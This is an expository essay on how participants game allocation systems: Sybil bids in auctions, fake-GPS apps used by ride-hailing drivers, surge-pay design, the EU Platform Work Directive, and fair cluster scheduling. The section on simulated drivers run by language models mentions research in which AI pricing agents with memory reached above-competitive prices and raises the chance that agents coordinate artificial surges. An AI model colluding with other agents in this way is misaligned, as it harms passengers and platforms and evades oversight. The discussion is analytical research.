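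VCG keeps a participant with one account from gaining by lying, because their report can't affect the price they face. A second account removes this protection, since each account's bid can lower the other's price. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call a mechanism false-name-proof if reporting truthfully under one name is best whatever the others do. They show that VCG is false-name-proof when each extra item adds less value the more items there are, as with ten identical slots and people who want one each. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* adds that only the combined valuation of the other bidders has to meet this condition.

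Transport often doesn't meet that condition. Two friends traveling together may want two seats or none, and a driver bidding for work might accept a ride to a distant suburb only if it came with a ride back.

False names can also backfire. If the rival wanted just one seat and valued it at 4, an honest bidder would pay 4 for both seats, but a bidder posing as two people would pay 4 for each. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019), in *VCG Under False-name Attacks*, study when this risk keeps bidders honest. In their model there are two identical items, and each bidder wants either one or both. With two bidders, VCG is incentive compatible even when false names are possible, if each bidder is at least two-thirds likely to want only one item. In their calculations, honesty is more fragile with three or more bidders, and no such threshold works for every distribution of values.

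### What false-name-proof rules cost

Changing the payment rule can't fully repair VCG. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction always gives the items to the people who value them most. The van example illustrates their argument. If two separate people value one seat each at 9 and the rival values the pair at 10, the two should win. Neither can pay much more than 1, because either would still have to win after reporting a value just above 1.

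A single person who values each seat at 9 could pose as those two people, so a false-name-proof rule has to let her buy both seats for about 2. But then someone who values each seat at only 4, and should lose to the rival, can claim to value each at 9 and also get both for about 2. So the rule gives someone a reason to lie even without a second account.

False-name-proof auctions exist, but they waste value. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) describe the simplest one in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*. It sells everything as one lot in a second-price auction, so splitting a bid is useless because one account has to win the whole lot. But if two people value one seat each at 9, they lose to the rival's bid of 10 for both seats, and 8 of the possible 18 in value is lost. A better version gives the winner only the items they need and offers the rest to the next-highest bidders,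 but that doesn't help here because the rival needs both seats.

The loss can grow with the number of items. Gafni and colleagues cite a proof that, under reasonable conditions, no false-name-proof auction of $m$ items can guarantee more than $2/(m+1)$ of the best possible total value. For two seats the limit is two thirds, and for ten it is 18 percent. This is a worst-case limit, and typical losses may be much smaller.

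Planners that can't charge users are even worse off. Majority vote between two outcomes is strategyproof, but anyone with enough email addresses can win it by voting repeatedly. Conitzer and Yokoo report that the best false-name-proof replacement, in a sense, is to follow the vote if it is unanimous and otherwise toss a coin. Under this rule, if 100 people want one outcome and one person wants the other, each outcome has a 50% chance.

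Some newer rules resist fake identities better in narrower settings. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design (2026)* proves that, in a class of auctions for bidders with limited budgets, nobody gains by splitting into several identities that all buy or all sell. The result wouldn't apply to a driver who poses as her own passenger, because she is both buyer and seller.

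The planner can also check identities without checking every account. In Conitzer and Yokoo's scheme, the planner asks for identification only from a group of accounts that might belong to one person who is gaining from the split. In the van example, it would ask both winning accounts for identification. The bidder can provide it for only one, so the planner removes the other, and the remaining bid of 9 loses to the rival's 10. A ride-hailing app could similarly check only the drivers and passengers whose trips are about to earn a bonus.

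This would stop someone who had invented thirty people. It probably wouldn't have stopped the Singapore group, because a real person stood behind each borrowed account and could have answered the app's questions for a fee. Checks still help by making extra accounts more expensive. In the van example, a second account can be worth up to 9 to the bidder, so it would have to cost at least that much to deter them. A Gojek account that earned $25 a day would bring in about $750 a month, so the app would have to make accounts very expensive or catch the fakes quickly.

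Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, derives a cost threshold of this kind for large markets where participants trade bundles of goods. Nag also proves that the gain from misreporting disappears as the market grows only if each party's share of all identities shrinks to zero. This is reassuring about schemes that move prices, but not about schemes like the Singapore group's, which used a tiny share of Grab's accounts to claim fees and didn't need to move any price.

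### Drivers who are somewhere else

Ride-hailing apps usually offer a booking to a driver near the pickup point, so drivers have a reason to misreport where they are. In Jakarta, staying near pickup points meant spending hours on a parked motorbike outside popular restaurants. Vice reports that Gojek drivers bought apps that faked their GPS position so they could wait somewhere more comfortable. Indonesians call these apps *tuyul*, after a kind of ghost. Privacy International's *Apps help Indonesian delivery drivers bypass platform restrictions* adds that sellers on WhatsApp and Telegram supplied instructions, including how to evade Gojek's detection.

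Many drivers told Vice that everyone would benefit if they could get orders without sitting in an exact spot. They may be right about food delivery, since a driver ten minutes away causes no delay if the kitchen needs fifteen. But a distant driver does delay a passenger who is already waiting at the curb. And if every driver claims to be at the restaurant door, the app can't identify which ones are close.

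Drivers can also use false locations to collect higher fares. In August 2024, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men with selling hacked phones and fake-GPS apps to more than 800 drivers. Insurance Journal's *Screwber and Fake GPS* (2024) reports that the scheme allegedly took $40 million in surge fees over six years, an average of up to $50,000 per driver. *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes drivers who also falsify their routes to justify longer, more expensive trips.

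In August 2018, Grab responded with a feature that blocked drivers who used fake-GPS apps, according to Tempo's *Grab Indonesia Launches 'Anti Tuyul' Feature*. The feature has the same weakness as the device checks that failed against simulated cars on Waze, because the driver controls the phone.

### Paying drivers to say where they are

A planner could instead try to make drivers want to report their true locations. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006) uses a taxi dispatcher as its example. In each period, every driver reports a location. The dispatcher sends the cars according to the plan that maximizes the drivers' total expected earnings, now and in the future. It then pays each driver the total that all the other drivers earned in that period.

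As under VCG, each driver's payoff then rises and falls with the total that the planner maximizes. So each driver does best by reporting truthfully in every period, as long as the others report truthfully from then on.

These payments are ruinously expensive. If 1,000 drivers together earn $100,000 in an evening, the dispatcher owes each of them nearly $100,000, or $99.9 million in all. Cavallo and colleagues therefore add a fixed charge, which makes the full payment to driver $i$

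$$T_i = \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(\hat{s}_j, a_j) \; - \; (1-\gamma)\,V_{-i}(s^0).$$

Here $r_j(\hat{s}_j, a_j)$ is what driver $j$ earns by carrying out instruction $a_j$ from the reported location $\hat{s}_j$. $V_{-i}(s^0)$ is the other drivers' expected total earnings under the best plan from everyone's starting positions $s^0$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is how much a dollar in the next period is worth now, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ spreads the charge evenly over time. A driver's reports can't change the charge, so the charge doesn't affect the incentive to be honest.

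Suppose two drivers start the evening at a known depot, and one passenger will request a $20 ride. Each driver is equally likely to be the closer one by then. The closer driver would spend $2 reaching the passenger and earn $18, while the farther one would spend $8 and earn $12. Each driver expects the other to earn $9 on average, so each pays a charge of $9. The table shows what the farther driver gets, ignoring discounting.

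| Farther driver's report | Own earnings | Payment for the other driver's earnings | Fixed charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True location | $0 | $18 | −$9 | $9 |
| Claims to be closer | $12 | $0 | −$9 | $3 |

Without the payments, this driver would earn $12 by lying and nothing by being honest. The payments leave the driver $6 better off being honest than lying. The closer driver, who is honest, also ends up with $9, and the dispatcher breaks even.

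### Whether this could work on a real app

The dispatcher in the model knows everything about the drivers except where they are. Real apps have data on fares and roads and can predict travel times fairly well, but they lack data on which drivers have to be home by six or are also taking rides from a rival app. In one special case, Cavallo and colleagues drop the assumption that the dispatcher knows everything but location. Drivers would then report their prior beliefs too, but only one participant can act at a time.

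That special case also avoids a computing problem. With 100 zones and 1,000 drivers, there are $100^{1000}$ possible arrangements of the fleet, so no dispatcher could find the best plan by checking each one. A shortcut makes the optimal plan easy to find when only one participant acts at a time, as when several jobs wait for the same server. But taxis all move at once, so a real dispatcher would have to approximate the best plan, and payments of this kind may then fail to keep drivers honest.

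The model also assumes the dispatcher can enforce its instructions. Drivers on real apps can refuse a ride or cancel it. The couriers in Singapore accepted their deliveries but didn't carry them out.

The payments could also make drivers lose money. If the passenger in the example cancels, neither driver earns anything, but both still owe $9. A dispatcher that expected some cancellations would set a lower charge, but a driver would still lose money on an evening with more cancellations than usual. Cavallo and colleagues acknowledge that participants would sometimes want to quit. They suggest letting people sign up again whenever the system returns to a known state, as it might every morning. This could suit a taxi company whose cars start at a depot, but Uber drivers start from home whenever they like. The proof also requires everyone to discount the future at the same rate, which seems unlikely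 when some drivers need today's earnings for rent.

Sybil identities are a more serious problem. The payment to one account depends on what the others earn, and the dispatcher calculates those earnings from the reported locations. If a driver runs a second account and records a fake $20 trip on it, the payments to the first account and to every other driver in the fleet each rise by up to $20. The model also has no defense against fake passengers, because it takes passenger requests as given.

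Verifying drivers' locations looks more practical than using these payments. An app can't observe how much somebody values a seat, but it can soon check where a driver was. If the driver claims to be two minutes away and takes ten, the passenger notices, and the app can compare promised and actual arrival times over many trips. Traffic would explain an occasional delay but not a consistent pattern. The passenger also has good reason to report the arrival honestly, unless she is colluding with the driver.

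## Driver pay that removes the reason to game, and AI assistants that read the rules

Uber drivers can generally decline a trip request without penalty, even when the app knows exactly where they are. During a surge, some decline short trips because they hope for a long one. Like drivers who log off together, they appear less willing to work than they are. But a driver can decline trips without coordinating with others, and a better pay rule can remove the reason to do it.

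Surge pricing traditionally multiplied fares. If the driver's map showed "1.6x", every trip from that area paid 60 percent more. Uber later began adding the same amount to each trip instead, such as $7.80, with an adjustment for very long trips. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) gives the theory behind the change. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber, and the research informed the new rule.

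### A 10-dollar trip and a 40-dollar trip

Suppose a driver normally earns $40 an hour, so a 15-minute trip pays $10 and an hour-long trip pays $40. A surge will end in ten minutes, and any trip that begins before then earns surge pay. The driver gets a request for the short trip. If she declines it, she will get another request in five minutes, equally likely to be for the short trip or the long one.

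The table compares doubling the fare with adding $25. The two options cost the same if the two kinds of trip are equally common. The last two rows give her earnings over the next 65 minutes, including ordinary work after the surge.

| | Surge doubles the fare | Surge adds $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the $10 trip | $20 | $35 |
| Pay for the $40 trip | $80 | $65 |
| Earnings if she accepts the short trip | $53 | $68 |
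| Average earnings if she waits for the next request | $65 | $65 |

When the surge doubles fares, she gains about $12 by declining the short trip, because she has time to start only one surge trip and the long one would bring an extra $40 instead of $10. When the surge adds $25 to each fare, both trips bring the same extra pay, so declining only wastes five minutes.

The comparison reverses if the surge lasts all evening. With the added sum, four short trips in an hour would earn her $140, while a long trip would earn her $65, so she would start declining long trips. Doubled fares would pay her $80 an hour for either kind of trip.

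### How large the added sum should be

Garg and Nazerzadeh model a single driver who receives trip requests at random times, sees how long each trip will take, and accepts or declines it. The area switches at random between normal and surge periods, and a trip's pay depends on the period in which it starts. They call a pay rule incentive compatible if accepting every request maximizes the driver's long-run hourly earnings.

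Pay proportional to trip length is incentive compatible when there are no surges. Long trips keep a driver busy for longer, but a driver who holds out for them loses at least as much by waiting as they gain. Surges can give drivers paid this way a reason to decline short trips during a surge and long trips at other times, since a long trip at the normal fare may make them miss the next surge.

Garg and Nazerzadeh derive a rule that can fix both problems. For a trip of length $\tau$ it pays

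$$w(\tau) = m\tau + z\,q(\tau),$$

where $m$ and $z$ are constants that differ between normal and surge periods. For a trip that starts in a surge, $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the area is back to normal when the trip ends. If surges begin at rate $\lambda$ and end at rate $\mu$, this is

$$q(\tau) = \frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}\left(1 - e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\tau}\right).$$

Suppose normal periods last an hour on average and surges 15 minutes. Then $q$ is 57 percent for a 15-minute trip and 79 percent for an hour-long one. The second part of the pay should therefore be only 39 percent larger for the long trip, although it takes four times as long. A fixed sum is a fair approximation, except that it overpays very short trips, since $q$ is just 18 percent for a three-minute trip.

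During a surge, there is always a pay rule that makes it worthwhile for drivers to accept every trip. In normal periods, such a rule exists only if the platform's target for average earnings is not too far below what drivers make in a surge. If the gap is too large, drivers will turn down some trips to wait for the surge, however the platform divides up normal pay.

Adding a fixed sum to a driver's pay works in more of the conditions that apps usually face than multiplying the pay does. In a typical surge, driving is 1.1 to 3 times as valuable as at other times, and a driver can complete only one or two trips before the surge ends.

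Garg and Nazerzadeh also analyzed 503,383 trips from early 2017 by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing company in Texas that multiplied fares during surges. For each trip, they found a second driver who was free nearby and compared the two drivers' earnings over the next 90 minutes. Long trips became more valuable as the surge multiplier rose, but short trips did not. Even in large surges, drivers who accepted a short trip would often have earned more by declining it.

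The researchers then recalculated everyone's pay using added sums, keeping the total cost the same. Trips of all lengths became more valuable as the surge grew, and short trips in large surges were worth about $15 an hour more. RideAustin's drivers never worked under this rule, so the data can't show whether they would have declined fewer trips.

The model leaves out other drivers and trip destinations. Adding a sum to drivers' pay doesn't stop a group of them from logging off together, because the sum still grows when fewer drivers are online.

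### Paying for the place a driver leaves

A trip to a quiet suburb can be a bad deal for the driver, however long it is, if the driver has to return without a passenger. In *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms*, Ma, Fang and Parkes (2018) propose prices that depend on a trip's origin, destination and time.

They illustrate the problem with the end of a Super Bowl game. Ten minutes before the finish, two drivers are at the stadium and a third is nearby. A platform that matches only current supply and demand sends both stadium drivers away with passengers who will pay little. The crowd then comes out and finds no cars, and the price jumps. A driver who expects this will decline the early trip and wait.

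In the example's units of money, a driver who disobeys instructions and waits earns 25 after costs, compared with at most 5 for following them. Waiting also makes drivers and passengers better off in total. The best plan has all three drivers at the stadium when the game ends and creates a total benefit of more than 200, while the shortsighted plan creates at most 25.

Let $\Phi_{a,t}$ be the amount by which the total benefit would rise if one more driver were at place $a$ at time $t$. Under Ma and colleagues' mechanism, a trip from $a$ to $b$ that starts at $t$ and ends at $t'$ pays

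$$p = \Phi_{a,t} - \Phi_{b,t'} + c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the drive. A trip therefore pays more if it takes a driver away from a place that will soon need drivers, and less if it ends in such a place.

In one version of the example, an extra driver at the stadium is worth 70 when the game ends. A long trip costs the driver 20 and takes the rest of the evening, so it pays 70 − 0 + 20 = 90. A short trip costs 10, and then the driver has to quit early, which costs another 5, so it pays 70 + 5 + 10 = 85. The driver earns 70 after costs either way and has no reason to prefer one trip to the other.

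Ma and colleagues prove that no driver can gain by declining a dispatch as long as the others accept theirs. This remains true after a driver has disobeyed, because the platform then makes a new plan from the drivers' current locations. The platform uses no penalties. It also never charges drivers, whereas Cavallo and colleagues' payment scheme for taxi dispatch can.

The mechanism is incentive compatible for drivers but not strategyproof, because whether a driver does best by obeying can depend on what other drivers do. In another example, the platform tells one driver to stay in zone B, where a single passenger will pay at most 8, and tells a second driver to stay in zone A. If the second driver goes to B anyway, the two drivers can get at most 4 each, because the mechanism treats drivers in the same position equally. The first driver would then do better in A, where a trip pays at least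 5.

Ma and colleagues use this example to prove that no strategyproof mechanism can always do four things at once: find the best plan, balance its budget, treat people in the same position equally, and charge passengers no more than their ride is worth to them. A plan that the platform announces once and never revises would be strategyproof, but one driver's mistake could leave a passenger without a ride even when another car is available nearby.

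The platform must know every trip that people will request over the next half hour or so, what each passenger would pay, and where and when each driver will start work. The drivers must at least be confident that it knows all this. They must also have the same costs, stay until the end of the period, and not care where they finish, which rules out anyone who wants to finish near home.

Real platforms can forecast demand well enough to approximate some of this, but they would have to ask passengers what a ride is worth to them, and passengers may gain by misreporting. Ma and colleagues show that no mechanism can find the best plan and balance its budget while also giving drivers a reason to follow the plan and passengers a reason to report truthfully.

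### A legal duty to explain the rules

Drivers also need to know how their pay works for these rules to work as intended. A driver may decline a trip to a suburb if they don't know that the fare covers the empty drive back. Many platforms have hidden even the destination until pickup. Experienced drivers phone the passenger to ask where they're going, then cancel if the trip isn't worth it.

Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters their automated systems use, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's own data or behavior influences decisions. The requirement covers decisions about who gets work and what each job pays, and it applies to self-employed drivers as well as employees.

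Platforms must provide the information in writing, in "clear and plain language", by the first working day, again before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. Wang and Fielbaum interpret the duty as covering parameters and logic but not formulas. A driver might therefore learn that fares rise when few drivers are available, but not that the threshold is nine.

Article 7 of the directive also restricts verification. It bars platforms from collecting personal data about workers who are not offering or performing work, and from processing workers' private conversations with one another. The first ban would make it harder to check whether drivers who have logged off are still sitting in the airport parking lot.

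Most drivers in the EU don't have these rights yet, because each member state must first write the directive into national law. The deadline was December 2, 2026. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only three of the 27 countries (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) had done so. About half of the others were debating bills, and France was still drafting one.

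In the final count, four EU countries met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The fourth is probably Lithuania, which is listed with the other three in the tags on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). The Czech Republic expected the main parts of its law to apply from January 1, 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026).

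### Simulated drivers with and without the rules

A driver can give an AI assistant a rule written in plain language. Wang and Fielbaum simulated what might happen next on a platform that pays idle drivers to move to zones that need them. They compared two policies. Under the reactive policy, the platform counts the requests each zone has just lost and offers drivers money to move to those zones. Under the anticipatory policy, it forecasts demand for the next half hour and makes an offer only if it expects the move to bring in more commission than it costs.

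A language model makes each driver's decisions, with instructions to maximize that driver's net income. It can accept or decline passengers and paid offers to move, or drive to another zone without pay. It always receives recent fares, demand and the driver's recent history. In half of the tests, it also receives six paragraphs of rules written to the standard of Article 9.

The researchers used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Jev, an inexpensive model that chooses from a fixed list of options. Both models answered every question in a test of whether they understood the rules.

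The first experiment had ten drivers and three zones in a line, with commuters traveling toward the business district in the morning and back in the evening. Disclosing the rules raised drivers' income with both models and under both policies. The share of requests served rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, and drivers made fewer unpaid moves.

The platform's profit also rose, except with Jev under the reactive policy, where it fell from 17.8 to 15.1. The reactive policy responds only after it has lost requests, so some unpaid moves by drivers help it. Profit under this policy was highest at about ten such moves per driver. Disclosure reduced Haiku's moves from 15.0 to 10.9, which is closer to that level, but reduced Jev's from 9.4 to 4.9, which is further from it.

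The rules given to drivers in this experiment even described a way to push up fares. If a driver rejects a passenger, the platform does not count that driver as available, so the zone's next fare can be higher. The models still rejected almost no passengers. Rejecting one was probably unprofitable for a lone driver, who lost the fare and went to the back of the queue.

### Manhattan with 500 drivers

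The second experiment used Manhattan's road network and 52,461 requests based on taxi records from one day in March 2016. Jev ran all 500 drivers. The table shows the effect of disclosing the rules.

| | Reactive policy | Anticipatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offers declined, before and after | 78%, 25% | 81%, 27% |
| Daily payments to drivers for moving | +$3,430 | +$620 |
| Daily commission | −$1,990 | +$950 |
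| Daily platform profit | −$5,420 (−3.7%) | +$330 (+0.2%) |
| Daily income per driver | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |

When drivers could not read the rules, they turned down most paid offers to move but often went where the platform wanted them anyway. Under the reactive policy, they made about 930 of these unpaid moves a day, which saved the platform money. Once they could read the rules, they took the payments.

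Much of the reactive platform's extra spending was wasted. Nearly half of it came after 8 p.m., when the platform was paying drivers to go to zones that had lost requests during the evening rush. By the time the drivers arrived, few new passengers were waiting. The anticipatory policy avoided this loss because it made fewer and cheaper offers, and only where they were expected to pay off.

Wang and Fielbaum call the anticipatory result a "win-win-win". Compared with drivers who obey every instruction, the self-interested drivers raised their own income, the platform's profit and the share of requests served by 10 to 12 percent each. But most of this gain also appeared without disclosure, and it started from a low base, since obedient drivers earned $520 a day under the anticipatory policy and $592 under the reactive one. Even after disclosure, the anticipatory policy paid drivers 2.6 percent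 less than the reactive one and served 1 percentage point fewer requests, so drivers and passengers don't share the platform's clear reason to prefer it.

### When only some drivers have an agent

Wang and Fielbaum also tested cases in which only 100 or 250 of the 500 drivers had agents and the rest obeyed every instruction. The table shows how each group's daily income per driver differed from what it would have been if everyone had obeyed.

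| Agents and policy | With an agent, rules hidden | With an agent, rules disclosed | Obedient, rules hidden | Obedient, rules disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, reactive | +$20.80 | +$7.10 | −$4.50 | −$2.70 |
| 250, reactive | +$8.10 | +$5.90 | −$5.50 | −$6.50 |
| 100, anticipatory | +$87.10 | +$90.40 | +$2.00 | +$2.70 |
| 250, anticipatory | +$70.60 | +$72.90 | +$9.60 | +$2.20 |

Drivers with agents mostly took fares from other drivers under the reactive policy, but under the anticipatory policy they found passengers whom nobody would otherwise have served. The anticipatory policy made so few offers that obedient drivers could wait a long time in quiet zones, while drivers with agents left. Each unpaid move was associated with 0.8 to 1.4 extra trips across the whole market, compared with at most 0.27 under the reactive policy.

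An agent was worth less when more drivers had one. Under the anticipatory policy, the gain fell from about $90 a day when 100 drivers had agents to between $51 and $56 when all 500 did.

In the first row, drivers with agents lost about two thirds of their advantage when their agents read the rules. More information can leave a group of competitors worse off even if each uses it well, but the agents may also have used it badly. They read in the disclosed text that an offer always pays more than the drive costs. That is true, but a driver on a paid move can't pick up passengers along the way. When all 500 drivers had agents, the average payment they accepted under the reactive policy fell from $7.60 to $5.90 after disclosure.

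The experiment doesn't show how a skilled strategist would exploit the rules, and the agents had few ways to try. They could decline offers, but they couldn't lie about facts, such as by faking their location or recording a trip that never happened. They also couldn't log off, talk to one another, or remember anything beyond the recent history in the prompt. Wang and Fielbaum point to earlier research in which AI pricing agents that kept notes reached prices above the competitive level, so agents with a memory might well learn to collude. All the drivers were simulated, so human drivers might react differently to the same text.

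These gaps matter because drivers and their agents can learn from the disclosed rules that each available driver lowers the fare in a zone with a shortage. The drivers at Reagan National had to work this out and then agree on when to switch off. Drivers who use the same model might not need to agree, since their agents may reach the same conclusion at the same time.

The Manhattan simulation showed a hint of this. After disclosure, simulated drivers in the same zone made the same move more often, especially around 8 p.m. This did no visible harm, but the drivers had no way to log off the app. Letting drivers log off and passengers refuse high fares would make the simulation a much better test of whether disclosure encourages artificial surges.

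## Padded requests for shared computing, from clusters to AI agents

A ride-hailing platform can change what it pays drivers when they game its rules, but operators of a shared computing cluster often have no prices to change. A cluster is a group of connected machines, and a program called a scheduler decides whose jobs run on them. Each job consists of many smaller tasks. The scheduler needs figures for how many processors and how much memory each task will use, and these come mostly from users.

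Users often ask for more than they need, and many do so in good faith. *UBIS Utilization aware cluster scheduling* explains that resource needs differ between tasks and change while a task runs, so users have to request enough for the peak. Many create jobs with convenience software and don't know what those jobs require, so they accept the default or pick a cautious figure. A large gap between what users request and what they use is therefore weak evidence of strategic misreporting.

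Some users do game the scheduler, though. Parkes notes that users of Condor, a scheduler for scientific computing, could get more computing time by misstating the priority of their jobs. He thought Condor worked well enough among small groups of friendly scientists, but expected trouble once companies and other organizations joined.

The best-known attempt to fix the problem is *Dominant Resource Fairness*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011). Their talk, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, describes two real cases of cheating. One cloud provider set separate quotas for "map" tasks, which process pieces of data, and "reduce" tasks, which combine the results. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they wrote their map work to run in the reduce slots. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 percent of the time, so users added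 busy loops, code that occupies a processor without doing anything useful.

The search company measured use instead of asking users to report it, but users still fooled it because they wrote the programs it was measuring. Navigation apps have the same problem because they collect data from phones that belong to drivers. The talk names neither company, and it doesn't say how many users cheated or how much harm they did.

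### Sharing processors and memory

When users share only one resource, an old rule called max-min fairness keeps them from gaining by asking for more than they need. Each of $n$ users is entitled to $1/n$ of the resource, and those who want more divide whatever the others leave unused. If three users share some processors and one wants only 20 percent, the other two can have 40 percent each.

Tasks need memory as well as processors, however, and in different proportions. Ghodsi and colleagues show that a scheduler that keeps as much of the cluster busy as possible rewards lying. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and 100 GB of memory, and each of two users has tasks that need 1 processor and 2 GB. Memory runs out at 50 tasks, so they can run 25 each. One user then claims that her tasks need 2 processors. If that were true, 50 of her tasks would use all the processors and all the memory,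 so the scheduler gives her tasks priority. She might get the whole cluster, even though her tasks actually leave half of the processors idle.

Dominant resource fairness, or DRF, extends max-min fairness to several resources. A user's dominant resource is the one of which they hold the largest share, and that share is their dominant share. If user $i$ runs $x_i$ tasks, each needing $d_{ir}$ of resource $r$, and the cluster has $C_r$ of that resource in total, the dominant share is

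$$s_i = x_i \max_r \frac{d_{ir}}{C_r}.$$

The scheduler keeps these shares as equal as it can by always giving the next task to the user with the smallest one.

In the standard example, the cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Cara's tasks need 1 processor and 4 GB each, and Dan's need 3 processors and 1 GB. Each of Cara's tasks takes two ninths of the memory, so memory is her dominant resource. Each of Dan's takes a third of the processors, so processors are his. After one task each, Cara has the smaller share of her dominant resource, so she gets the next task, which brings her to four ninths. Dan's second task then brings him to two thirds, and Cara's third task brings her to two thirds as well. Cara is now running 3 tasks and Dan 2, which together use all 9 processors and 14 of the 18 GB.

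The table shows what happens if Cara lies and Dan doesn't. As in the theory, it allows fractions of a task.

| Cara's report for each task | What she receives | Real tasks she can run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 4 GB (true) | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |
| 1 processor, 6 GB | 2.25 processors, 13.5 GB | 2.25 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 processor, 3 GB | 3.6 processors, 10.8 GB | 2.7 |

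Each lie gets her more of one resource but less of the other, and her tasks need both. To run more than 3 tasks, she would need more than 3 processors and more than 12 GB, which would put her dominant share above two thirds. DRF would raise Dan's dominant share to the same level, so he would also be using more of both resources than before. This is impossible because the honest allocation already uses all the processors. The same argument works for any number of users who each need some of every resource, whether or not the others are honest, so DRF is strategyproof.

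A market would use more of the cluster than DRF does, but it would not be strategyproof. Suppose Cara and Dan each start with half of every resource and trade at competitive prices. If both are honest, Cara gets enough for 4.1 tasks and Dan gets enough for 1.6, with nothing left over. If Dan claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, he gets enough for 1.8 tasks and Cara drops to 3.6. Under DRF the same lie gains him nothing, and the 4 GB it leaves idle is part of the tradeoff for being strategyproof.

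DRF also guarantees each of $n$ users at least $1/n$ of some resource, which not every strategyproof rule does. Ghodsi and colleagues compare it with a rule that adds up each user's shares of the different resources and makes the totals equal. In their example, that rule gives one of two users 43 percent of the processors and 43 percent of the memory, so that user would do better with half a cluster of their own.

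### Lies that DRF does not cover

DRF removes the reason to pad a request, whether the scheduler relies on what users report or measures what each task consumes. Adding a busy loop to make a task appear to need more processor time would hurt its owner, as in the third row of the table. The loop would still help its owner at the search company, where the reward was a dedicated machine outside the sharing rule. Ghodsi and colleagues tested DRF on rented Amazon machines and on a simulated week of Facebook's jobs. They measured how fast jobs finished and how fully they used the machines, so the tests can't show whether real users became more honest.

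The proof also covers only a single moment with a fixed set of users. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) objects that the economic theory behind rules like DRF ignores how jobs arrive and finish. A job that gets more resources finishes sooner, which changes who competes for the machines afterward. A false request that gains a user nothing now might therefore help them later.

DRF also assumes that each task needs its resources in fixed proportions. *Capturing Resource Tradeoffs in Fair* points out that programmers can often write the same task in several ways, for example with more memory and less processing. A user who reports only one version may describe it truthfully but hide the flexibility that would let the scheduler fit everyone's tasks in.

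A second account defeats DRF, much as it defeats VCG. If Cara opens one and splits her tasks between the two, the scheduler balances shares among three users instead of two. Each of the three gets one task. Cara's accounts then have shares of two ninths each and Dan has a third, so each of her accounts gets a second task. Only 2 processors remain, too few for another of Dan's tasks. Cara now runs 4 tasks and Dan runs 1. A university that ties accounts to staff records can probably prevent this, but a public cloud service would find it harder.

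Finally, DRF doesn't account for how important or urgent a task is, so nobody can exploit it by exaggerating urgency. If Cara's tasks were routine tests and Dan's were due tomorrow, the two users would still get equal shares.

### Rationing without prices

A planner that wants to give more to people who need more has to ask them how much they need. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) studies how to do this without charging anyone. Its motivating examples are charities and medical supplies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one nonprofit received over 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and had to rely on what hospitals and clinics said they needed. A scheduler with a fixed stock of machine hours is in a similar position.

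In their model, the planner visits participants one at a time. It announces a rule, hears how much the participant wants and hands over an amount that it can't take back. It knows how needs are distributed in general but not what any particular participant needs. Someone who needs $d$ and receives $x$ gets a benefit of

$$\min\{x, d\} - \alpha \max\{x-d, 0\}.$$

Each unit up to the participant's true need adds 1 to their payoff, and each unit beyond it subtracts $\alpha$, since somebody has to store or dispose of the excess. At each visit, the planner compares the current participant's fill rate, the fraction of their need that it meets, with the fill rate it expects to achieve for those still waiting. It tries to make the lower of the two as high as possible.

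A planner that gives everyone 60 percent of what they ask for will get inflated requests. A group that needs 30 hours would get 18 if it asked for 30, so it asks for 50 and gets 30. A cap avoids this. If the planner gives each group what it asks for, up to 25 hours, the group that needs 30 gets 25 whether it asks for 30 or 300. A group that needs 10 hours could ask for 25 and get them, but the extra 15 would leave it worse off.

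Salamat and colleagues prove that every truthful rule in their model works like a menu. The planner decides which amounts are available, and each participant gets the available amount they like best. A cap is a menu with every amount up to a limit. The planner could also leave gaps. If it offered only 4 hours or 10, the participant who is indifferent between them would need

$$\frac{4 + 10\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

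hours. With $\alpha = 1$ this is 7, so anyone who needs 6 gets 4 and anyone who needs 8 gets 10. Since participants face a fixed menu when their turn comes, these rules are strategyproof.

With two participants, a cap is the best truthful rule if the penalty for excess is low enough. When the penalty is very high, another truthful rule can do better. In one example with $\alpha = 10$, the best cap scores about 0.35 on the planner's objective, which runs from 0 to 1, while a menu with one gap scores about 0.37. The improvement is small, and the menu is much harder to explain to users.

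The paper then measures what happens if the planner ignores strategic reporting. In 1,440 simulated settings with three participants each, the planner announces the rule that would be best if everyone were honest, and the participants misreport whenever it benefits them. Compared with honest reporting under the same rule, the loss is largest at intermediate supply levels, averaging 36.4 percent when the stock is 40 percent of expected need and 34.0 percent when it is 60 percent. Participants gain less from exaggerating when supplies are very scarce, because the planner limits even the largest requests, and when supplies are plentiful, because everyone gets what they need anyway.

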